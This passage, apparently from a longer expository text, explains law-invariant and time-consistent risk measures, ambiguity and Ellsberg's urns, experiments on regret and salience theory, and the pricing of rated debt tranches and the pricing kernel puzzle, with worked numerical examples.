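| 9, 0 | 6, 3 | 6 and 5 | 5.67 |

Both positions lose 9, 6, 3 or 0 with equal chances, yet today's figure differs between them, so it is no longer law-invariant. Together, the two steps give weights of 4/9 to the larger loss and 2/9 to the smaller loss at the worse node, and 2/9 and 1/9 to the larger and smaller losses at the better node. In the second arrangement, the loss of 0 comes at the worse node and gets a weight of 2/9, while the loss of 3 gets only 1/9.

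A valuation is conditionally law-invariant if, at every date, it depends only on the distribution of the final payoff given the news so far. The composed ES has this property at the nodes but not today. Beiglböck and colleagues propose a weaker property, adapted law invariance, which requires two losses to have the same value only when they have the same distribution and news about them arrives in the same way. Assuming a continuity condition and that every possible loss carries some risk, they prove that the time-consistent risk measures with this property are exactly those that apply a law-invariant measure at each step, working backwards. If the whole measure is coherent, each step uses one of Kusuoka's combinations of expected shortfalls.

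### What survives both requirements

Full law invariance leaves far less choice. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, consider bounded payoffs and a sequence of periods, each of which brings a new random number, uniformly distributed and independent of the past. This plays the role that an atomless space plays for a single date. Let c₀(X) be the sure amount that an investor considers as good as X today. They assume that

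- a sure amount is worth itself;
- a payoff that is never smaller than another, and sometimes larger, is worth more;
- a small change in the payoff in every state changes the value only slightly;
- at any level of wealth, a bet to win or lose a given sum is unattractive if the chance of winning is small enough;
- c₀ is law-invariant and time-consistent.

These conditions hold if and only if

c₀(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

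for a continuous, strictly increasing function u. The investor therefore maximises expected utility, and uses the same u at every later date with the probabilities updated for the news. Drapeau, Kupper and Reda (2010), in *A Note on Robust Representations of Law-Invariant Quasiconvex Functions*, show that the condition on bets is unnecessary if a mixture of two payoffs is never worth less than the worse of them. The function u is then concave.

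For risk measures, Kupper and Schachermayer add cash additivity, which means that a sure extra loss raises the figure by its own amount. They can then drop the continuity and betting conditions, and need only that every possible loss carries positive risk. The measures that remain are the entropic ones,

R_t(L) = (1/γ) log E[e^(γL) | news up to t],

with the expected loss as the limit when γ tends to 0 and the largest possible loss as the limit when γ tends to infinity. Negative values of γ are also possible, but describe someone who likes risk. Only the two limits are coherent, so a regulator who insists on coherence, law invariance and consistency must choose between ignoring risk altogether and looking only at the worst case.

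In earlier actuarial work, Hans Gerber similarly showed that a law-invariant premium rule must have the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) if it is consistent for *every* piece of information that an insurer might receive first. Kupper and Schachermayer's result requires consistency only along one fixed sequence of news.

### Why only expected utility remains

Beiglböck and colleagues give a proof for cash-additive measures that needs only two periods. The first step is to show that if a loss is independent of the first period's news, tomorrow's risk figure for it must be the same at every node. Otherwise there would be two equally likely events, A and A′, with a higher figure after A than after A′. A contract that imposes the loss only after A has the same distribution as one that imposes it only after A′, but consistency would make the first contract riskier today, which contradicts law invariance.

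Next, suppose that the first period's news selects one of several distributions for the loss. The first step showed that tomorrow's figure for each distribution equals today's figure for it, and consistency lets the bank replace each distribution with that sure amount. The replacement does not depend on what happens at the other nodes, which is the independence property that the ES example violated. Andrey Kolmogorov, Mitio Nagumo and Bruno de Finetti showed around 1930 that, under monotonicity and continuity conditions, an average with this property has the form u⁻¹(E[u(L)]). Cash additivity also requires u(x + m) to be a linear function of u(x) plus a constant, for every m. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this.

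Kupper and Schachermayer's original proof uses a random walk. They start with a coin toss for a small stake and add the sure amount that brings its risk to zero. They then choose γ so that the entropic measure also gives this bet zero risk. Repeating the bet produces a random walk, and by consistency both measures give it the same value under any rule for stopping it within a fixed time. Stopping the walk when it reaches one of two levels produces almost exactly a payoff with two possible amounts, and more complicated rules approximate any bounded distribution. These approximations improve as the stake shrinks, so the two measures must agree on every payoff.

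The surviving measures are awkward for insurers because they show no benefit from pooling independent risks. Kupper and Schachermayer note that a law-invariant, time-consistent risk measure adds up the risks of independent losses. With γ = 0.01, the entropic figure for the fire policy that pays 100 with probability 1% is 1.70. For 10,000 independent policies it is about 17,000, although the expected claims are 10,000 and their standard deviation is about 1,000. The 97.5% ES of the total is about 12,300.

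### News that arrives continuously

In continuous time, researchers often define consistent valuations through a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE). An ordinary differential equation usually starts from a known initial value. A BSDE starts from a random final amount, here the loss L at date T, and works back to its value today:

−dY_t = g(Y_t, Z_t) dt − Z_t dW_t, with Y_T = L.

Here W is a Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a sequence of coin tosses, and represents the news. Y_t is the risk figure at time t, and Z_t measures how strongly it reacts to news. The function g, called the generator, is the charge per unit of time for this exposure. If g is zero, Y_t is the expected loss given the news so far. The valuation is consistent because solving the equation back to any intermediate date and then continuing from there gives the same result as solving it in one step.

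Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*, determine which of these valuations are law-invariant. Earlier work had given sufficient conditions but had not shown that they were necessary. If a sure amount keeps its value over time, and under some regularity conditions, the generator must be

g(y, z) = k(y)|z|².

The square comes from how Brownian motion scales. An exposure of 1 for a year produces the same normal distribution as an exposure of 2 for three months and none afterwards. A charge of |z| would total 1 in the first case and 2 × ¼ = ½ in the second, so the value would depend on when the news arrived. A charge of |z|² totals 1 in both cases.

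Each such valuation is a certainty equivalent with a function u that satisfies u″ = 2ku′. Cash additivity makes k a constant, which gives the entropic measure with γ = 2k. The result also covers the case where a sure amount changes in value over time in a non-random way, for instance because of discounting. The law-invariant valuations are then still certainty equivalents, but u can vary with the date, and the valuations need not be entropic.

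Bensaid and colleagues also prove that, for valuations defined by BSDEs, law invariance today implies conditional law invariance at every later date. If two losses had the same conditional distribution tomorrow but different risk figures, one could keep each loss only in the states where the first had the higher figure. The two resulting losses would have the same distribution today but different figures, which would violate law invariance today.

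### Asking for less than consistency

A regulator may care only whether a position is acceptable, meaning that its risk is at most zero. Two weaker requirements are then natural. A position should be acceptable today if it will be acceptable at every node tomorrow, and unacceptable today if it will be unacceptable at every node tomorrow.

ES meets the second requirement, because today's ES is never below the average of tomorrow's, but it fails the first. Suppose a position loses 10 or gains 20 after the first node, and loses 1 or gains 2 after the second, with all four outcomes equally likely. The ES over the worst three quarters of outcomes is zero at both nodes, but today it is (10 + 1 − 2)/3 = 3.

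Kupper and Schachermayer report Stefan Weber's theorem that a law-invariant convex measure meeting both requirements must be a shortfall risk measure. Such a measure is the smallest amount m for which E[ℓ(L − m)] is at most zero, where ℓ is an increasing loss function. The floor on expected utility that Armstrong and Brigo proposed for traders is an acceptance rule of this kind. It meets both requirements because today's expected utility is the average of tomorrow's. *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences* (Lacker, 2015) links such acceptance and rejection rules to how measures of the distance between probabilities, such as relative entropy, add up over successive steps.

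The regulator still gives up consistent comparisons of *how* risky two positions are. Bensaid and colleagues show that a shortfall risk measure with a convex, strictly increasing loss function is fully time-consistent only if that function is linear or exponential.

### Committing to a plan

The savings investor who maximised the probability of reaching 115 has no consistency problem, because this probability is an expected utility, with u equal to 1 at 115 or above and 0 below. The investor who distorted probabilities generally does have a consistency problem, and so does a mean-variance investor.

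A mean-variance investor starts with 100 in the two-period market where the stock doubles or halves, and maximizes the mean of final wealth minus 1/162 of its variance.

| Strategy | In the stock now | After a rise | After a fall | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the first plan | 40 | 24 | 48 | 109.5 |
| Start with that plan, then revise it | 40 | 36 | 36 | 108.9 |
| Anticipate the revision | 36 | 36 | 36 | 109.0 |

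The first plan is the best one today, and the quantile formulation finds it. This plan puts more into the stock after a fall than after a rise, which brings the two branches closer together and reduces the variance of final wealth as seen from today. Once the first period is over, only one branch remains, so the investor no longer has this reason to vary the holding and prefers to hold 36 in the stock in either case. Switching to 36 raises the value by 0.5 at both nodes but lowers today's value by about 0.6.

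Commitment preserves the best value but requires the investor to follow a plan they will later want to change. To commit, they could buy the final payoff from a bank as a single contract instead of producing it by trading, but this works only if they cannot resell the contract.

### Playing against one's later selves

The economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1955 that people who cannot commit should treat their future selves as other players in a game. Each self chooses the best action given what the later ones will do. In the example, the investor knows they will hold 36 in the second period whatever happens, and the best response is to hold 36 now. This equilibrium is worth 0.5 less today than the first plan, but the investor will never want to deviate from it.

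In continuous time, a single self controls the portfolio only for an instant. In *Dynamic portfolio selection for nonlinear law-dependent preferences* (2023), Liang, Xia and Yuan therefore consider an investor who departs from a strategy between t and t + ε and then returns to it. At each date, the investor values final wealth by a functional of its conditional distribution. The strategy is an equilibrium if, as ε shrinks, no such departure yields a gain in proportion to ε. They derive explicit equilibria for some preferences outside expected utility when expected returns and volatilities are not random.

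When market conditions are random, it can be hard even to prove that an equilibrium exists. In *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets*, Cao, Liang and colleagues (2025) study an investor who weighs expected utility against the variance of log returns. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the shocks to market conditions are independent of the shocks to prices, or if the investor's positions are bounded. Otherwise, they construct an approximate equilibrium with an error of the order of the squared correlation between the shocks.

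The equilibrium portfolio also depends on the criterion. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (2025) uses a version of mean-variance preferences in which the investor always prefers more money to less. The equilibrium holding again does not depend on wealth or the path of prices, but it contains more shares than under the usual version. In *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty* (2025), the investor's risk aversion changes at random, and part of the equilibrium portfolio hedges against those changes.

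### The cost of composing

The remaining option is to compose one-step valuations and give up law invariance for the final payoff. Dynamic programming then works, and the investor never wants to change the plan later. For a stream of payments, Beiglböck and colleagues show that if interest rates are not random and each step is cash-additive, the valuation depends only on the total discounted loss and the arrival of news about it. Payment dates have no separate effect.

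But the figure depends on how often the bank calculates it. Suppose daily losses are independent and normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 million. The 97.5% ES of the ten-day total is 7.4 million. Composing ten daily ES figures gives 23.4 million, because each day adds 2.34 million. If the bank keeps the 97.5% level but divides the ten days into ever shorter steps, the figure grows without limit.

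Composed ES can also give great weight to very unlikely events. If a bank loses 1 million only when an event with a probability of 2.5% occurs on each of ten independent days, the composed figure is the full 1 million, although the probability of the loss is about 10⁻¹⁶. A bank that composes ES therefore has to choose the level at each step and the length of the step together.

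## Ellsberg's urns and lotteries with linked outcomes

Law invariance requires a probability for every event, but people often have to choose without knowing the probabilities. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. The known urn has 50 of each colour, and the unknown urn has an undisclosed mix. A bet on a colour pays 100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is that colour. Ellsberg expected many people to prefer betting on red from the known urn to betting on red from the unknown urn, and to have the same preference for black.

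A person who strictly prefers the known urn for bets on either colour cannot have increasing law-invariant preferences under any probability P. Let k and u be the probabilities under P of drawing red from the known and unknown urns. If u were at least k, betting on red from the unknown urn would first-order dominate the same bet on the known urn, so the person could not strictly prefer the known urn. Therefore u < k. The same argument for black gives 1 − u < 1 − k, so u > k, a contradiction.

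The proof applies to both expected utility and cumulative prospect theory because it does not assume that k is one half or that the person dislikes risk. It relies on the theorem that increasing law-invariant preferences respect dominance, and that theorem requires the states to be finely divisible. The preferences must also be increasing, which rules out a person who enjoys suspense and so prefers a 50% chance of winning to both a 40% and a 60% chance.

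Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that a fair coin can remove the uncertainty about the odds. If a person tosses the coin to decide which colour to bet on, they win with probability 50% whatever the unknown urn contains. Paying extra for the known urn is then a waste of money. But this works only if both sides of the bet are available, and someone who insures a house against floods of unknown frequency can't toss a coin to decide which side to take.

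### How common the preference is

Yoram Halevy measured the effect in an experiment published in 2007. Each of 142 participants chose a colour to bet on from each of four urns with ten balls, then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A correct colour paid $2 for 104 participants and $20 for the other 38. At least one colour in the unknown urn must have a probability of one half or more, and participants chose their own colour, so anyone with increasing law-invariant preferences should have valued the unknown urn at least as highly as the known one. But 114 participants (80%) gave the two urns different prices, and the known urn had the higher average price.

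The remaining two urns also offered a 50% chance, but in two steps. In one, a random draw made every number of red balls from 0 to 10 equally likely. In the other, the draw made the balls all red or all black. Only 23 participants gave both urns the same price as the known urn, although all participants had the probabilities. All but one of the 23 also gave the unknown urn that price, compared with 6 of the other 119 participants.

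Many people may therefore dislike the unknown urn because they treat it as a two-step gamble, as well as because they lack information. But careless answers could explain part of this pattern, since someone whose prices vary by a few cents fails both tests.

Experiments with business owners, actuaries and managers have found the same general preference for known chances. This preference can reverse when winning is unlikely. Suppose the known urn has ten balls of each of ten colours, and the unknown urn has an undisclosed mix of them. Ellsberg thought a significant number of people would rather bet on a single colour from the unknown urn. If they do so for every colour, law invariance fails again, because each of the ten colours would need a probability above 10%.

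### When choices reveal a probability

In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a probability and a utility function from a person's choices. Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, derived the probability without requiring expected utility. They dropped Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the choice between two payoffs must not depend on the amount they pay in states where both pay the same.

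In its place, they strengthened Savage's axiom about comparing likelihoods. The stronger axiom concerns two events that cannot both happen, and a larger and a smaller prize. If a person would rather receive the larger prize in the first event and the smaller in the second than the other way round, the axiom requires the same preference for any other larger and smaller prize, whatever the person receives in the remaining states. Together with Savage's other axioms, this guarantees a probability under which the person's preferences are law-invariant and respect dominance. State-dependent utility satisfies the sure-thing principle but generally not the stronger axiom, while the reverse is true of rank-dependent utility.

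Another of Ellsberg's examples shows how a preference for known chances violates the axiom. An urn contains 50 green balls, 50 yellow balls and 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown mix.

| Bet | Red | Black | Green | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 25% to 75% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25% to 75% |

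Someone who prefers known chances chooses bet 1 over bet 2 and bet 3 over bet 4. The bets in each pair differ only in whether red or green pays, yet the first choice suggests that the person thinks red more likely, and the second suggests green. Only the payoffs on black and yellow change between the pairs, and under the axiom that change should not affect the choice.

### Many probabilities at once

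In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model of such preferences called maxmin expected utility. The person has a set of probabilities, called priors, and values each payoff at its lowest expected utility over the set. If the priors put the share of red balls in Ellsberg's unknown urn between 40% and 60%, a bet on either colour is worth only as much as a 40% chance of winning.

Having several priors does not always violate law invariance. For example, expected shortfall at the 97.5% level depends only on the distribution, even though it is the highest expected loss over all priors that multiply the probability of each state by at most 40. In 2002, Massimo Marinacci found a condition that rules out such cases. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) explains that all the priors must agree on the probability of at least one event whose probability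 is strictly between 0 and 1. Under this condition, a law-invariant investor with maxmin preferences must maximise expected utility under a single probability.

A case with six equally likely states shows why. Suppose all the priors agree on the probability of the event {1, 2, 3}. Law invariance means that relabelling the states leaves the investor's preferences, and therefore the set of priors, unchanged. So all the priors give that probability to every event with three states. Since {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} have the same probability, so do states 1 and 4. The same argument works for any two states, so every prior gives each state a probability of 1/6, and there is only one prior.

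The known urn meets Marinacci's condition if every prior gives red a probability of 50%. Strzalecki restates the condition in terms of choices, showing that it holds exactly when there is an event for which the person's bets satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility. He also extends Marinacci's result to variational preferences, which penalise implausible priors instead of excluding them.

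Grant and Kajii (2005), in *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors*, argue that the condition is more restrictive than it looks, because it excludes a useful class of preferences. In one simple case, the investor gives a weight of 5% to the worst possible outcome and 95% to expected utility. The priors are mixtures of 95% of P with 5% of any other probability. The probability of every event that is neither certain nor impossible therefore varies across the priors. For heads on a fair coin, it ranges from 47.5% to 52.5%.

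Such an investor can exhibit the Allais paradox, a violation of expected utility. Suppose they value money in proportion to its amount. They can have 120 for certain, or a lottery that pays 125 with probability 33%, 120 with probability 66% and nothing with probability 1%. The lottery is worth 0.95 × 120.45 = 114.4, so they take the sure amount. If a 66% chance of 120 is then replaced by a 66% chance of nothing in both options, the choice is between a 33% chance of 125, worth 39.2, and a 34% chance of 120, worth 38.8. They now choose the 33% chance of 125, although both options changed in the same way.

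However, this investor is equally cautious about Ellsberg's two urns if P gives red a probability of one half in each. Law-invariant preferences with several priors can therefore explain Allais's paradox but not Ellsberg's.

### Law invariance for known risks only

A natural response is to require law invariance only where the probabilities are known. *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events* (Epstein and Zhang, 2000) uses a person's choices to identify the events they regard as unambiguous, and derives a probability for those events alone. *Partially Law-Invariant Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024) applies a similar idea to risk management. It fixes a source of information whose probabilities the manager trusts, such as a simulation with known parameters. A risk measure is partially law-invariant if it gives the same value to any two positions that depend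 only on this source and have the same distribution.

Suppose a manager trusts that a coin is fair but knows only that the share of red balls in an urn is between 40% and 60%. The manager calculates expected shortfall over the worst three quarters of cases for each plausible probability and reports the highest figure. Each position in the table loses 100 in the stated event and nothing otherwise.

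| The position loses 100 if | Probability of loss | Highest expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| the coin lands heads | 50% | 66.7 |
| the coin lands tails | 50% | 66.7 |
| the ball is red | 40% to 60% | 80 |
| the ball is black | 40% to 60% | 80 |
| heads and red, or tails and black (coin independent of the ball) | 50% | 66.7 |
| heads and red, or tails and black (link unknown) | 0% to 100% | 100 |

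If the manager's best estimate is that half the balls are red and the coin is independent of the ball, all these positions have the same distribution. A fully law-invariant measure would assign each of them a risk of 66.7. The partially law-invariant measure also assigns 66.7 to each of the two bets on the coin, but adds 13.3 for a bet on either colour.

The last two rows use Raiffa's coin. Combining the coin with the ball removes the uncertainty about the urn only if the manager is sure that the two are independent. Otherwise, the coin might always match the ball, which could make the loss certain. Similarly, a bank that knows the distribution of one risk may be unsure how it combines with others.

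The weaker requirement complicates the mathematics. Shen and colleagues find that the general formula for partially law-invariant coherent measures looks little like Kusuoka's combinations of expected shortfalls. They recover a similar formula only under a stronger version of the property. Halevy's results also suggest that partial law invariance may describe people's behaviour poorly, since most of his participants gave different prices to bets with the same known probability.

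### Planning for the worst plausible market

Investors face similar uncertainty about the expected return on shares. If they do not know P, they cannot identify the cheapest payoff with a given distribution. *Cost-efficient Payoffs under Model Ambiguity*, by Carole Bernard, Gero Junike, Thibaut Lux and Steven Vanduffel, therefore considers the cheapest payoff that is at least as good as a target distribution F₀ under every plausible P. In the simplest version, "at least as good" means first-order dominance.

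The solution depends on finding a least favourable probability P*. Let ℓ* be the ratio of P* to the risk-neutral probability in each state, which is high where money is cheap. P* is least favourable if ℓ* tends to be lowest under P* itself, in the sense that its distribution under every other plausible probability dominates its distribution under P*. If ℓ* has a continuous distribution under P*, and under some technical conditions, the cheapest payoff is

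X* = F₀⁻¹(F*(ℓ*)),

where F* is the distribution of ℓ* under P*. This is the usual cost-efficient payoff for an investor who believes P*. It has distribution F₀ under P*, and because it increases with ℓ*, its distribution is at least as good under every other plausible probability.

In the Black–Scholes market of the savings investor, suppose the drift is at least 7%, but its exact value is unknown. The least favourable drift is 7%. An investor who wants to receive 115 with a probability of at least 94.1% must then pay

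115e^(−0.05) Φ(1.567 − 0.1) = 101.6,

compared with 100 if they knew that the drift was 9%. They receive 115 if the share ends above 76.8, instead of 78.4. If the drift is in fact 9%, they succeed with probability 95.2%, so the extra 1.6 has bought a higher chance of success than they asked for.

In this example, the plausible drifts must all be above the interest rate or all below it. Otherwise, a payoff that rises with the share price would be cheap under some drifts and expensive under others. The paper also covers uncertainty about volatility, using a weaker form of dominance that reflects risk aversion. Under further conditions, the investor plans for the lowest drift and the highest volatility. This result assumes that the investor trades only once, because continuous trading in the Black–Scholes model would reveal the volatility.

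The paper also shows that, under its assumptions, every robust cost-efficient payoff is optimal for some investor with maxmin expected utility and a concave utility function. That investor makes the same choice as an expected-utility investor who believes P*, so their portfolio does not show whether they are uncertain about the drift or only pessimistic. Ellsberg's bets can reveal the difference because the worst case changes with the bet, from few red balls for a bet on red to few black balls for a bet on black. In the example, however, a low drift is the worst case for everyone who wants a payoff that rises with the share price.

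### Lotteries whose outcomes are linked

Law invariance can also fail when all the probabilities are known, if a lottery's appeal depends on what the alternative would have paid. Suppose lottery A pays 125 with probability 33%, lottery B pays 120 with probability 34%, and each pays nothing otherwise. The same random draw can determine both outcomes, or the two lotteries can be independent.

| Outcome | Probability with one draw | Probability if independent |
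|---|---|---|
| A pays 125, B pays 120 | 33% | 11.2% |
| A pays 125, B pays 0 | 0% | 21.8% |
| A pays 0, B pays 120 | 1% | 22.8% |
| Both pay 0 | 66% | 44.2% |

A person with law-invariant preferences compares V(A) with V(B). The link between the lotteries affects neither value, so it cannot affect the choice.

In regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, people also care about how much more the rejected lottery would have paid. Suppose that regret grows with the square of this amount. If one draw decides both lotteries, someone who chooses A has a 1% chance of missing out on 120, an average regret of 144. Someone who chooses B has a 33% chance of missing out on 5, an average regret of about 8, so B is more attractive. If the lotteries are independent, the average regret is about 3,280 for A and 3,406 for B, so A is more attractive.

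Salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published in 2012, makes the same prediction for a different reason. It assumes that people give extra weight to states in which the two payoffs contrast strongly. Suppose each step down the ranking of contrasts halves the weight. With one draw, the strongest contrast occurs when only B pays, which gives B an advantage of 0.01 × 120 = 1.2. A's advantage when both pay is 0.33 × 5 = 1.65, but it counts half, so the person chooses B. If the lotteries are independent, the strongest contrast occurs when only A pays, which gives A an advantage of 27.2. B's advantage when only B pays is 27.3, but it counts half, so the person chooses A.

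### The effect of splitting an event

Early experiments seemed to confirm that people respond to the link as regret theory predicts. But in 1993 Chris Starmer and Sugden showed that these experiments had also changed how the lotteries looked. Participants usually see a table with a column for each state. In the example, the table has three columns if one draw decides both lotteries and four if the lotteries are independent. With four columns, A's prize of 125 appears in two columns instead of one, and so does B's payment of zero. Someone who gives more weight to amounts that appear more often will find A more attractive for this reason alone. When Starmer and Sugden controlled for this event-splitting effect, the effect of the link was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

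Several later experiments on salience theory had the same flaw. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, therefore tested the theory on 296 students in Beijing. For 149 students, the number of columns changed with the link between the lotteries, as in the earlier experiments. The other 147 always saw five columns, with the same probabilities shown for each amount whatever the link. Each student made 35 choices and was paid for one, earning about 41 yuan on average, including 10 yuan for attending.

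The table shows how much higher the share of students choosing A was, in percentage points, when the lotteries were independent than when one draw determined both. The last column shows the further increase when the number of columns also changed.

| Lottery A | Lottery B | Effect of the link | Added effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 with 33%, otherwise 0 | 120 with 34%, otherwise 0 | +11 | +35 |
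| 95 with 25%, otherwise 5 | 76 with 30%, otherwise 5 | −1 | +26 |
| 145 with 30%, otherwise 22 | 104 with 40%, otherwise 22 | −14 | +42 |
| All three pairs | | −1 | +34 |

The pooled effect of the link has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the link is unlikely to have an average effect of more than about 5 points in the predicted direction. The effects of +11 and −14 are each statistically significant, but they are in opposite directions and come from a separate analysis of each pair, which the researchers had not planned in advance.

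The same students chose between lotteries with equal means and variances but opposite skewness. In one pair, the first lottery paid 135 with probability 64% and 60 otherwise, and the second paid 81 with probability 64% and 156 otherwise. Salience theory predicts that more people will choose the second type if high payments from one lottery coincide with low payments from the other. With the columns held fixed, 51% chose it in that case and 53% chose it when the high payments coincided as often as possible.

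These results favour law-invariant theories over regret and salience theory, but the splitting effect is a problem for all of them. Splitting a column changes neither the distribution of a lottery nor what it pays in any state, so no functional V can explain the effect, even one that depends on the state. The effect could arise if people weight each listed probability separately, as in the original version of prospect theory, without first adding up the probabilities of equal payoffs.

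Newer experiments find some sensitivity to the link, but in the opposite direction. Suppose there are three equally likely states, in which lottery C pays 10, 20 and 30 and lottery D pays 20, 30 and 10. They have the same distribution, so law invariance requires indifference. Regret and salience theory favour C because the largest difference is in the third state, where C pays 20 more, even though D pays more in the other two states.

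*Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), also by Loewenfeld and Zheng, finds that choices on average depart from indifference toward D. A minority of participants produce this pattern, while most show no sensitivity to the link. An earlier version in Loewenfeld (2024), *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, reports that no group of participants behaved as regret or salience theory predicts. It attributes the pattern partly to deliberate comparisons within each state and partly to how the choices were framed. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Correlation sensitivity*, give two possible explanations, that people respond less than proportionally to large differences or that they simply prefer the lottery more likely to pay more.

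### From small bets to investments

Laboratory choices, even over $2 bets, can show that a person's preferences are not law-invariant, because the experimenter controls the probabilities and how the lotteries' outcomes are linked. In a market, an observer usually can't tell whether an investor dislikes a share because of its distribution, its link with the investor's other wealth or doubts about the probabilities.

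It cannot show how much that person would pay to avoid uncertainty about a pension. The weak evidence for regret over a few yuan also doesn't rule out strong regret after missing a large rise in house prices. Someone who ignores the link between outcomes in a laboratory may not have noticed it. In experiments on diversification, participants tend to ignore changes in how returns move together when they read a description of the relationship, but they respond to those changes after sampling the returns themselves.

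Ellsberg's original choices were hypothetical, so people lost nothing by answering carelessly. Paying participants gives them a reason to think, but an experiment that pays for one randomly selected choice may understate their dislike of unknown chances. A participant can bet on red from the unknown urn in one question and on black in another, which has the same effect as Raiffa's coin.

Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that the preference for known chances was much weaker when people valued the bets separately instead of choosing between them. An investor who looks at a fund on its own may therefore care less about unknown probabilities than one who compares it with a fund that has a long record.

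The splitting effect suggests that savers' choices in the distribution builder, a law-invariant tool, could depend on whether the screen shows ten equal outcomes separately or as one group. An adviser can check for this by showing the same distribution both ways before buying the payoff.

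## Rated debt tranches and stock-index options

Large markets involve much more money than experiments that pay a few yuan, but no experimenter fixes the probabilities. Credit ratings show what happens when investors value a payoff by its distribution alone. Standard & Poor's rates debt mainly by its probability of default, and Moody's rates it by its expected loss. Neither measure depends on whether defaults happen in good or bad economic times, so the ratings are law-invariant.

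Suppose the interest rate is zero and a recession has a 10% probability. The kernel is 2.8 in a recession and 0.8 otherwise, so it averages 1. Two bonds each promise to pay 1 and have a 1% chance of paying nothing. The first defaults only in recessions, so the missing payment is worth 0.01 × 2.8 = 0.028 today and the bond is worth 0.972. The second is equally likely to default in every state, so it is worth 0.990. A rating agency would give them the same grade. An investor who relies on the grade and pays 0.990 for the first bond earns nothing on average for bearing the risk of a loss in a recession, when money is most valuable.

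Not all investors can value payoffs by their distribution alone. If prices in a frictionless market depended only on distributions, every price would equal the discounted mean payoff, and shares would earn no more on average than a bank deposit. But buyers of highly rated debt might value payoffs this way even if other investors do not.

### Senior tranches

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, argue that investors who rely on ratings are drawn to debt that defaults only under severe economic conditions, and that many structured products fit this description. Structured products divide the payments from a pool of loans into claims called tranches. Suppose a bank pools 100 loans that each promise 1 and pay nothing in default. The junior tranche promises 20 and absorbs the first 20 of losses, and the senior tranche promises 80.

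| | Probability | Kernel | Loans in default | Junior loss | Senior loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recession | 90% | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mild recession | 9% | 2.8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe recession | 1% | 2.8 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The pool's expected loss is 3, and the price of that loss is 1.6 times as much, or 4.8. The senior tranche's expected loss is only 0.1, but the price of that loss is 2.8 times as much, or 0.28. Pooling averages out losses specific to individual borrowers, and the junior tranche absorbs ordinary losses, so the senior tranche loses money only in a severe recession. An investor who demands the same compensation per unit of expected loss as on a single loan would pay 79.84 for a senior tranche that is worth 79.72.

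To test whether investors had overpaid in this way, Coval, Jurek and Stafford used stock-index options, whose prices show what investors will pay for money they would receive after a large fall in the market. They combined these prices with a model in which a company defaults if its assets lose too much value. They concluded that structured products "offer far less compensation" than other investments with comparable payoffs.

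The conclusion depends on how much of the default risk is common to all borrowers. In the example, suppose that 3.4 loans default without a recession, 7 in a mild one and 21 in a severe one. The price of a loan is still 0.952, but the senior tranche now loses only 1 in a severe recession, and the price of its loss falls from 0.28 to 0.028. A model can match the price of the loans and still misprice the senior tranche's loss by a factor of ten.

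Pierre Collin-Dufresne, Robert Goldstein and Fan Yang made an objection of this kind in 2012. They recalibrated the model to match credit spreads (the extra interest that companies pay over safe debt) at short maturities as well as at five years. Companies pay a spread even on debt due within a year or two, and the model can reproduce this only if some of them fail suddenly for reasons of their own. This makes more of the default risk specific to single companies, which lowers the fair compensation on senior tranches. The recalibrated model priced the tranches well before the financial crisis. To match senior tranche prices during the crisis, they had to include the possibility of a catastrophic fall in the market.

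The reply greatly weakens the evidence that investors overpaid before the crisis. But it does not show that most buyers looked beyond the rating, since a few well-informed traders could have kept prices fair while everyone else relied on the rating alone. The two studies are also hard to test against actual losses, because disasters severe enough to hit senior tranches are rare.

### The pricing kernel puzzle

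Index options allow a broader test. Suppose all investors prefer more money, have law-invariant preferences over their total wealth, agree on the probabilities and trade in a complete market. Each investor then holds a cost-efficient payoff, which never rises as the kernel rises. Total market wealth is the sum of these payoffs, so it never rises with the kernel either. If a broad share index represents total wealth, the kernel should therefore fall as the index rises. This prediction does not require investors to be risk-averse.

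To estimate the kernel, researchers need the price of money received at each level of the index, which they get from options, and the probability of that level, which they usually estimate from past returns. For example, an investor can buy one call with a strike of 99, sell two with a strike of 100 and buy one with a strike of 101. The combination pays 1 if the index ends at 100, less if it ends nearby, and nothing below 99 or above 101. Its cost divided by its expected payoff approximates the kernel at 100.

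In 2000, Yacine Aït-Sahalia and Andrew Lo, and separately Jens Jackwerth, estimated the pricing kernel for the S&P 500 index of US shares and found that it did not always fall as the index rose. Economists call this the pricing kernel puzzle. Sen (2025), in *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests for Shape Constraints*, recounts that early studies found the anomaly near the current level of the index, while later ones found a U shape, with money expensive after large rises as well as large falls.

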